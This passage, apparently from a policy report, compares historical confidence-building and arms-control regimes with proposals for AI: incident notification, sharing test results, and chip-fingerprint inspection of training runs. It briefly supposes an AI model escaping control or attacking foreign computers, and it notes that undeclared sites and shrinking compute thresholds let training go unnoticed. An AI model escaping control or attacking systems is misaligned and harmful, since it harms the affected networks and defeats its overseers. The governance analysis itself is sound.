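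No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. A country's allies could have used up its quota with friendly visits, but the participants promised not to exploit this loophole, and Warsaw Pact members stated that they would not inspect each other. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987 near Minsk, where a Western officer with a camera would previously have risked arrest as a spy. According to *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in effect no state could now mass its forces without facing prompt questions and mandatory inspection.

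### The Vienna Document

In 1990 the CSCE governments adopted the Vienna Document, which built on the Stockholm measures. They updated it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The table compares the main rules at three stages.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
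| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | At the host's choice | Mandatory invitation at 17,000 troops | Mandatory invitation at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check reported forces |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | A year's warning above 40,000 troops; two years' above 75,000 | At most one above 40,000 every three years |

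The Vienna Document added an annual exchange of information about forces, weapons and budgets. Other governments can check this information by visiting units, up to one visit for every 60 units a country reports. A government worried about another's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which the other government must give within 48 hours.

Lachowski's figures for notifiable exercises show how much military activity in Europe declined.

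| Year | NATO | Warsaw Pact or former members | Neutral and non-aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 21 | 25 | 2 | 48 |
| 1989 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| 1991 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1998 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2003 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of this decline was good news, because it came about as the Warsaw Pact dissolved, armies shrank, and commanders replaced field exercises with computer simulations. Inspections stayed frequent for longer. *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, an announcement from around 2010 by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (the renamed CSCE), reports about 150 inspection and evaluation visits a year.

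The measures also had some effect on how governments behaved during the upheavals of the early 1990s. In November 1990, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland declared that they could inspect any participating state, including their Soviet ally. Lachowski writes that the measures may have helped to bring about the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, but he gives the main credit to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

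### Exercises below the threshold

A reporting threshold lets governments avoid reporting an exercise by making it slightly smaller. In the late 1980s Warsaw Pact officers complained that West Germany had cut some divisional exercises to 10,000–12,000 troops, just below the threshold of 13,000. This could be seen as evasion or as success, because a smaller exercise is also less frightening. A government could also hold a large exercise and report it as a small one, or as several separate ones. In 1999 Germany asked Russia to explain Zapad-99, which simulated a NATO attack and allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops. Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the level that required notice. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates were several times that number.

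The rules also became less suited to modern armies. A 2010 OSCE article points out that the troop build-up before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia was too small to require observers, but large enough to start a war. Governments tended to use up a country's three inspections early in the year, leaving none for a crisis in the autumn.

Governments need not give advance notice of exercises that surprise even the troops taking part. They need only report them when they begin, and need not invite observers unless the exercises last more than 72 hours. An army has a legitimate reason to test its readiness this way, but an attacker could use the same exemption. In its review of 2014, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded a significant increase in large Russian exercises at short notice. One of them, with about 150,000 troops, began in late February 2014 as Russian soldiers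 were taking control of Crimea. Ukraine invited foreign military observers under the Vienna Document, but armed men stopped them from entering the peninsula.

The system faced a harder test before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine asked in 2021 about Russian forces near its border, Moscow ignored the request, saying it was not obliged to explain, according to Mamul.am, which draws on reporting by the Arms Control Association. In January 2022 Russia stopped accepting inspections, citing the pandemic. According to *Vienna Document*, an online encyclopedia article, the three Baltic states asked Belarus on 10 February for details of a joint exercise with Russia. Russia's ambassador in Minsk told a television interviewer that nobody needed to be concerned, because the exercise was too small to require notice. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there, some of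 whom advanced on Kyiv two weeks later.

The measures did not stop the attack, and satellite pictures and intelligence revealed more about it than any inspector could have. Still, by the reasoning above, other governments should have considered an attack more likely when Russia turned inspectors away. The pandemic made the refusals weaker evidence, because it gave governments that were not planning an attack a reason to refuse too.

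### What remains of the European system

Russia permanently stopped implementing the Vienna Document in March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). It had already rejected a modernisation proposal that 34 governments put forward in 2019. Germany and its allies still exchange data and host visits, and Mamul.am reports that 50 countries had sent their military information by February 2023. Zagorski (2024), by contrast, calls the Vienna Document "not operational" amid the war. Both descriptions are fair, because the procedures still work, but mainly between countries that do not expect to attack each other. The European Leadership Network (2025) calls the document "partly effective".

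In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, a Russian delegate, Kravchenko (2025), gave Moscow's reasons in June 2025 for not sharing military data. He argued that the data would go to governments that were not meeting their own obligations, and that Western countries had passed information about Russian targets to a "third party", evidently Ukraine, for use in strikes. He also listed notifications that France, Czechia and others had failed to send to Russia. He left out who started the war, but he described a real limit on these measures, since information about where an army keeps its units is reassuring in peacetime but helps an enemy choose targets in wartime.

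### A treaty without inspectors

In September 1986, while the Stockholm delegates were finishing their work, members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva to strengthen the treaty, which had no provision for inspection. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The negotiators had not found a form of inspection that both sides would accept. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

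The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, along with the United States and Britain. The country greatly expanded its biological weapons programme while the treaty was coming into force, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the outbreak the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson could not investigate on site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team then found that on a single day in April most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind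 of the laboratory. Inspectors with the rights that the Stockholm conference granted for tank exercises might have established this within weeks.

At Geneva in 1986 the members agreed to send each other annual returns as a confidence-building measure. Governments would report on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and encourage publication and contacts between scientists. In 1991 they widened the returns to include defensive research programmes, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past work on biological weapons. The returns are due every 15 April, but nobody has the right to check them.

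The Soviet Union sent returns from the start while continuing its weapons programme. A return that nobody can check gives other countries little reason to believe it. The same government agreed at Stockholm to inspection of its army and honoured that agreement, while hiding one of the largest secret weapons programmes in history. A rival that took Soviet openness about military exercises as evidence of general honesty would have been badly wrong.

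Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the country's returns had not disclosed. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and Russia's return that year reported offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, and Russian inspectors toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to Russia's military laboratories.

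The lack of inspection also hurt countries that complied. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the United States had no way to prove otherwise. Members spent six years negotiating a protocol that provided for declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and commercial secrets.

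For more than three decades, fewer than half of the members sent a return in any given year. The share first passed half in 2021, when 92 of 183 members sent one, and was roughly 60% by 2024. Many of the missing countries are small and have little to report, so the rate reflects administrative effort more than hidden weapons. For the same reason, a full set of returns would not prove compliance. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) devotes chapters on the convention to China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The United States has for several years accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny.

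### Proposals for artificial intelligence

Researchers have proposed similar measures for AI. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) suggests several for military systems, including ways to mark autonomous vehicles. Workshop proceedings published by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 also proposed sharing incident reports and evaluations of general-purpose models. Rival governments had put almost none of these measures into practice by late 2026.

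| Measure | What a government or company would disclose | Who could check | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That a model has escaped control, caused harm or taken part in an attack | Victims, if the effects reach them; otherwise only the developer and its government | Agreed in principle by the United States and China; the EU and California require reports to their own authorities |
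| Sharing test results | Which dangerous abilities a model has, and how testers found them | Another institute with access to the same model | Practised among allies, not between rivals |
| Marking autonomous systems | That software, not a person, is controlling a vehicle | Anyone near enough to see or receive the signal | No government is known to have adopted it |
| Inspecting computing sites | How many chips a site has and what they are doing | Visiting inspectors, or devices that both sides trust | No agreement between governments |

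Incident reports have the same weakness as the biological returns, since a government that hides an accident may never be contradicted. Accidents are harder to hide when their effects cross borders. The Soviet Union could blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on bad meat because the anthrax stayed inside its borders, but a runaway AI model that attacked foreign computers would leave evidence with its victims. Domestic reporting rules could speed up alerts about such incidents, even though they weren't designed to reassure a rival.

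The closest equivalent to an annual return for AI is a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025, based on a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. In the first round, about 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, described how they manage risks. The OECD published their answers, but no inspector checks them. Test results are more useful because another laboratory can repeat the test. But that laboratory needs access to the model, which American companies have given to the British institute but not to a Chinese one.

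Marking addresses a narrower danger. If a drone boat swerves towards a warship, the captain needs to know whether somebody ordered the move or a program made a mistake. Horowitz and Scharre modelled their proposal on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which American and Soviet officers agreed on signals and rules for ships operating close together. A mark could show that no person was steering, but an enemy could also learn from it which boats it might trick or capture without killing anyone. The absence of a mark proves little, because a navy could leave it off. The Vienna Document already requires governments to demonstrate new types of major weapon to one another, but observers can't tell from watching a drone fly what its software will do in a fight.

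Inspecting computing sites would come closest to Stockholm. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in a data centre would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of the data, code and intermediate versions. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and have the developer repeat short stretches of training to show that the log really produces those fingerprints. If a forbidden training run had used 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

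1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The calculation assumes that inspectors know about every chip. A government could do forbidden work at an undeclared site, just as the Soviet Union did weapons work in laboratories it presented as civilian. Inspectors would then need other evidence, such as chip sales or power use.

Any rule would also need a threshold, which could become outdated much faster than the thresholds for European military exercises, which lasted decades. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered American companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold two years later with one-eighth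 of the computing, without having to report it.

### Disclosure that helps a competitor

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that rivals often fail to reach agreements because inspection thorough enough to expose cheating would also expose weaknesses. The calculation from the opening section can include this cost. With good inspection, a government gained 1 if both sides held back and lost 1 if it held back alone, so it needed to be 50% sure of its rival. Now suppose that admitting inspectors also costs it x in lost secrets, whatever the rival does. Holding back then pays when trust is above

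(1 + x) / 2.

At x = 0.6 the government needs to be 80% sure, the same as with no inspection. It is no more willing to sign, even if the inspectors are excellent at catching cheats.

Countries sometimes have good reason to fear losing secrets to inspectors. American officials said in 1999 that their spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. The Stockholm negotiators limited this risk by giving inspectors the information they needed for reassurance while withholding details that would help an enemy. An inspector can count tanks in a field without learning how their armour works, so the host could keep its vehicles closed and still prove that no invasion force was gathering.

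For frontier AI, the two kinds of information are much harder to separate. Outsiders need to use a model extensively to learn what it can do, but a competitor with that access can train its own model on the answers. Rivals who read a detailed report of a dangerous ability learn that it is achievable and may pick up hints about how to achieve it. An inspector who sees the training log learns the methods that give a company its lead, and one who copies the weights has the whole model. Shavit's fingerprints would help because they let inspectors confirm that a log matches a chip without copying the model, although somebody trusted by both sides would still have to examine the log. Counting chips and measuring a site's power use would reveal less, but would also give inspectors less evidence of what the site was for.

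Governments can change their views of how much they lose by allowing inspection. In 1955 the Soviet Union denounced Dwight Eisenhower's proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights as an attempt to legitimise espionage. In 1986 it agreed to let foreign inspectors fly over its military exercises. By then American satellites were photographing much of what the inspectors would see, so the Soviet Union had fewer secrets to lose, and its leader wanted the agreement.

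## Limits on new weapons and what governments did afterwards

Limits on weapons restrict governments more than advance notice and inspection, which left European governments free to build whatever weapons they wanted. Governments often learn whether their rivals will keep their promises only once the weapon becomes useful. The First World War tested the limits agreed at The Hague in 1899, and two decades of shipbuilding tested those agreed at Washington in 1922. State-backed hackers are still testing the rules on cyber attacks that experts drew up at the United Nations in 2015.

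### The Hague declarations

Tsar Nicholas II called the first Hague conference partly because Russia could not easily afford the new field guns its rivals were buying. Delegates from 26 countries met for ten weeks in 1899. They agreed only on a vague resolution about military spending, but also adopted declarations against three kinds of weapon.

One declaration from the Peace Conference at The Hague placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature" (Chest of Books, *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). William Crozier, an American delegate, had asked for the time limit because aircraft might one day be accurate enough to shorten wars. Another declaration banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. A third banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. According to the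 ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the gas ban applied only in wars between countries that had agreed to it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the war.

The United States rejected the bans on gas and expanding bullets. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody had yet made a gas shell, and that gas was no crueller than torpedoing a ship at night and leaving its crew to drown. Britain, which had used expanding bullets in colonial wars, did not join either ban at first. It joined both on 30 August 1907, according to the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). By then the balloon ban had expired and airships had begun to look useful. A second Hague conference renewed the ban that year, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not join.

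A German airship bombed Liège in the first week of the war, and German air raids later killed about 1,400 people in Britain. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. German officials argued that the declaration against gas projectiles did not cover the attack because a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain condemned the attack but released chlorine itself five months later. Both sides soon moved on to gas shells. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone in April 1917, when the United States entered the war, but the armies had already been ignoring it for two years.

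The ban on expanding bullets held much better than the ban on gas. Each side accused the other of using expanding bullets, but the main armies issued ordinary jacketed bullets throughout the war. These worked more reliably in fast-firing guns and stopped European soldiers well enough. Both bans came from the same conference and had the same legal form, and by 1914 every major power except the United States had accepted both. Probably only one held because generals stuck in trench warfare badly wanted gas and had little use for expanding bullets.

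The conference's procedures for settling disputes lasted longest. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in practice a list of arbitrators with a small office, still handles cases at The Hague. The same convention provided for commissions of inquiry, which Britain and Russia used in 1904 after Russian warships mistook British trawlers for torpedo boats and killed two fishermen. Officers from five countries established that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. These procedures helped governments that wanted to settle a dispute peacefully. But in July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia even though Serbia had offered to submit part of their dispute to The Hague.

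### The Washington Naval Conference

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they struggled to pay for. Japan spent nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy. The American government invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* calls the invitation seemingly surprising so soon after the Senate had refused to join the League of Nations. The other main item on the agenda was China's status, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

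On the opening day of the Washington conference, when delegates expected ceremonial speeches, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes named the ships he wanted each navy to scrap, a total of 66 ships and nearly 1.9 million tons. The United States would give up 30, including 15 under construction on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Hughes also proposed a ten-year halt in building new battleships, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*.

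The offer was conditional, so the United States would lose nothing if the others refused. But Hughes had made it in public and in such detail that he could hardly back out if they accepted. Congress might not have paid to finish all the ships, so the sacrifice was probably smaller than it looked.

Japan wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one. American codebreakers read a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its negotiators to settle for 60%, and Hughes held out until they did. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest naval power in its own waters.

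| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers allowed (tons) | Aircraft carriers allowed (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

According to a historical article by the U.S. Navy, most signatories had to scrap ships because the limits were lower than their existing fleets. By a common count, the United States gave up 26 ships, Britain 24 and Japan 16, including unfinished ones. Of the 15 American ships under construction, the navy completed two as battleships, converted two into aircraft carriers and disposed of the other 11. Apart from two British ships that the treaty specifically allowed, the three largest navies laid down no new battleships until 1937.

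No other conference in this history changed behaviour so quickly. All three governments wanted to save money, and each feared only that the others would keep building. The treaty gave navies six months to make most of the condemned ships unfit for war. It had no inspectors, but battleships took about three years to build, and foreign attachés could watch the shipyards, so no government could gain much by cheating before the others noticed.

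The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, and navies built up to these limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers because Britain wanted many of them to protect its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer and larger ones. By 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan had built or started about 40 cruisers with 8-inch guns.

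How much this shift undid the treaty depends on two quantities. Let r be the share of the money saved that governments spend on the substitute weapon, and s the fighting power that a pound spent on the substitute buys, compared with a pound spent on the limited weapon. The limit then reduces the arms race by

1 − rs.

If governments had put 30% of their savings from the Washington Naval Treaty into cruisers that were 70% as effective as battleships for the same money, the treaty would still have removed 79% of the competition. If they had spent all the savings on ships 90% as effective, it would have removed only 10%. These percentages are invented, but the first example is closer to what happened, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost less than a third as much as a new battleship and naval budgets stayed well below their 1921 level for years.

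In London in 1930, the three governments extended the battleship pause and set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese naval officers found the terms humiliating. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had forced the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the next year. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japanese governments increasingly planned for a conflict with the Western powers, and a fleet 60% the size of the American one looked too small for that. Some Japanese cruisers were already more than a tenth over the weight limit. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

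The limits ended more because Japan's aims changed than because of cheating or the shift to cruisers. The conference did little to change what the American and Japanese navies thought of each other, since both kept preparing for a Pacific war throughout the 1920s. It helped end a naval rivalry between Britain and the United States, but those two governments had far fewer reasons to fight than the United States and Japan did.

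### Cyber rules at the United Nations

Governments have never agreed on a limit on cyber weapons like the battleship ratios, but they have agreed on norms, which are standards of conduct without legal force. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted 11 norms by consensus in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The experts wrote that such norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States," which would make the norms useful for judging whom to trust. The General Assembly unanimously called on all members to be guided by the report.

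Under the best-known norm, governments should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, through cyber operations that violate international law. A government that considers its attack lawful can therefore say it has respected the norm. The report's summary leaves out the condition about international law, which makes the norm look stricter than it is.

Six months after the experts finished their work, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Several governments have since blamed other governments for operations against infrastructure.

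| Date | Operation | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Power cuts in western Ukraine | The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence |
| December 2016 | Malware opened circuit breakers and cut power in Kyiv | The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence |
| June 2017 | NotPetya, malware disguised as ransomware, spread from Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide | The United States, Britain and others blamed the Russian military |
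| Exposed in 2023 | Volt Typhoon, hidden access to American power and communications networks | The United States and its allies blamed China |
| December 2025 | Attack on Poland's energy system | Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB security service |

Russia and China deny responsibility. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) describes the Volt Typhoon hackers as lying dormant so they could disrupt American systems in a later crisis. The norm covers damage, so it is doubtful whether such preparation breaks it. Hidden access to a country's power stations looks like spying to that country until somebody uses it.

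According to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*, the Polish attack could have cut off 500,000 people had it succeeded. Holyrood also reports a British estimate that hostile states were behind about 75% of incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. In August, Jones's *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a years-long campaign against American power companies and federal agencies. Jones's *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (2026) describes a case in which investigators suspected a state but had not established that one was responsible.

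Western governments use such operations too. During the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, much of Caracas lost power. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes Donald Trump crediting "a certain expertise we have," and SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* says officials confirmed to the *New York Times* that cyber attacks had caused power cuts. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* found evidence of physical damage at three or more substations, so hackers may have caused only part of the blackout. Maduro had blamed an American cyber attack for a huge power cut in 2019, but RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* says most experts dismissed the charge and blamed decaying equipment. An outsider who saw only the power cuts would have had trouble telling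 the false accusation from the later, better-founded one.

### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The next UN expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. The General Assembly then set up both a smaller expert group, which the United States favoured, and a working group open to all UN members, which Russia had proposed. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, and a second open working group ran until July 2025.

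The second group's most practical achievement was a directory of officials to contact about serious cyber incidents, which opened on 9 May 2024. More than 115 countries had joined by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. The UN sends the contacts a test message every six months, and in March 2025 diplomats and technical staff practised using the directory. Officials can use it to ask another government to stop criminals operating from its territory. It is less useful when a government ordered the attack, because that government can reply and deny responsibility.

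In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), governments described their meetings as an important confidence-building measure. They reaffirmed the 11 norms and left open whether to add binding obligations. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that follows the talks, thought the text might contain only what every government could accept. Many delegates had spent the first two days repeating old positions, but they reached consensus unusually early on the final day, by 11 a.m.

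The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that its first session, in March 2026, ended without an agreed agenda. Delegates adopted one at the first full meeting on 20–24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that delegates disagreed that week over who should appoint the leaders of two working groups and over governments' right to object to outside organisations taking part. Several countries warned that AI was making it faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The two working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

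A week before the July meeting, the European Union accused Russia's FSB of sabotaging heat and power plants in Poland and imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called for legally binding agreements at the meeting. Calling for a treaty commits Russia to little, though it may sincerely want one, since its own networks are also targets. Without a way to prove who carried out an attack, a government could break even a binding rule and deny it.

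### Why some limits held

| Limit | Could rivals see a breach? | Did governments want the same thing? | Cost of giving up the weapon | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air, 1899 | Yes | Only while aircraft were of little use | Almost nothing in 1899, high by 1914 | Long-range artillery, with a much shorter reach |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Yes | Until the war reached a stalemate | Almost nothing in 1899, high by 1915 | Gas from cylinders |
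| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Usually, from wounds | Yes, once Britain joined | Low | Ordinary bullets |
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, years before completion | Yes, for about a decade | Loss of power and prestige, but large savings | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure, 2015 | The damage, but often not the attacker | Only in part | High, since attacks are cheap and easy to deny | Criminal groups, hidden access |

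A limit could fail even when everyone could see it being broken. The chlorine at Ypres was plainly visible, but Germany was already at war with the countries that might have punished it. By contrast, rivals who saw a battleship being built had time to respond before it could fight. Cyber attackers prepare out of sight, and victims may need months to identify them.

Governments found it easy to renounce gas and bombing in 1899 because neither was yet of much use to them. That made agreement more likely but the promise poor evidence of restraint. The battleship treaty required governments to give up ships they had already paid for, so accepting it showed much more about what they wanted at the time. It did not show what a Japanese government would want 12 years later.

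The AI summits have set no comparable limit. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would have some of the advantages of the battleship treaty, because large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and hard to hide. But more efficient training could make the cap obsolete, and developers could also get round it by giving a finished model more computing power to work through each problem, much as admirals turned to cruisers. A promise not to use models for cyber attacks would have most of the weaknesses of the 2015 norms.

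### Can a broken rule still restrain governments?

*Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* concludes that the Hague conferences had little effect on warfare in the first quarter of the twentieth century. Defenders of such rules look at a longer period. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the 1899 declaration set gas apart from other weapons before any army depended on it, so people could condemn its use in 1915 as a violation. Governments banned it again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

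The European armies hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they had large stocks. Fear of retaliation could explain this even if the norm against gas had no effect. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Jeffrey Legro, in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, and found that the habits and preferences of the armed services explained restraint better than the strength of the rules did.

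American restraint is harder to explain by fear of retaliation alone. The United States had neither joined the 1899 declaration nor ratified the Geneva Protocol, and by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against it with gas. But Franklin Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, saying that civilised opinion had outlawed it, and American forces kept to this even in battles with heavy casualties, such as Iwo Jima. Military reluctance and concern for allies in China probably also contributed, but Roosevelt evidently thought the stigma was real enough to cite as a reason.

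The ban on chemical weapons became much stronger once governments added inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared stocks by 2023. Violations continue, but they still bring penalties. In July 2026, the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* (2026) announced sanctions against seven people and two institutes.

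So far, countries have used cyber norms mainly as grounds for complaint. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) justified the EU's sanctions as a response to breaches of both international law and the norms of responsible behaviour. Agreed rules make it easier for countries to act together, because they don't first have to argue about whether an attack on a power station is acceptable. There is much less evidence that the norms have prevented attacks. Russia and China may deny attacks because breaking the rules is embarrassing, but they may also do so only to avoid sanctions. Trump spoke of turning off the lights in Caracas as an achievement, which is awkward for the norms' defenders.

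## What keeps a process going between meetings

A government that thinks another has broken a rule needs somewhere to complain, and both sides need officials who remember what they agreed. A single conference provides neither, because the delegates go home and the host's staff move on to other jobs. A series can build on its earlier results if it has most of the following:

- A fixed next date gives officials a deadline for doing what they promised.
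- A record of promises shows new ministers what their predecessors accepted.
- Staff who outlast any one host can keep that record and chase late replies.
- A decision rule settles whose agreement a result needs.
- A place for complaints lets governments deal with a suspected breach before it turns into a public quarrel.

The table compares the AI summits with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the long-running talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, and the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance with their arms agreements from the 1970s onwards.

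| | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue | Consultative Commission | Autonomous-weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next date | Depends on a volunteer host | Fixed only up to May 2027 | At least two sessions a year | Members agree on dates each time |
| Record | No central one | Co-chairs' summary of the discussion | Confidential | Reports that every member accepts |
| Staff | The host's officials | Four UN offices | Permanent officials on each side | UN disarmament staff |
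| Decision rule | Each government decides whether to sign | No power to bind anyone | Both governments must agree | Consensus |
| Complaints | No procedure | No procedure | Yes, in private | No agreed limits to complain about |

### How hosts run the AI summits

The host of an AI summit chooses the guests, sets the agenda, drafts the text and supplies the staff. This let Britain hold the 2023 Bletchley summit less than five months after announcing it. A prime minister who has publicly backed a summit will also press other leaders to contribute to it.

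The drawback is that the next host may care about something else, and nobody is responsible for defending what the last one started. For example, nobody followed up on the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series has no central secretariat, no transparent way of choosing hosts and no system for checking progress from one summit to the next. Switzerland's role as the 2027 host became certain only in New Delhi in February 2026.

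The gaps between summits have also grown, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine, then twelve, then sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow roughly five- to sixteenfold between those last two summits.

### A proposal for two tracks

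Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) set out options for giving the summits a more durable structure. Its 30 contributors included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, staff of Google DeepMind and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley. The memo also drew on a workshop attended by organisers of earlier summits. Not every contributor endorsed every recommendation.

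| Question | Recommendation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Leading AI countries bid when their region's turn comes, and the group chooses two years ahead | Favours countries with money |
| Who provides the staff? | A small lasting team, plus the host's own officials | Someone has to keep paying for it |
| Who takes part? | A core group on advanced AI and a wider group on public benefits | The core group may look like a club |
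| Who sets the agenda? | The core group for advanced AI, under a plan covering several years; the host for everything else | Hosts lose some freedom |
| How often? | Once a year, with technical meetings in between | More work for small governments |

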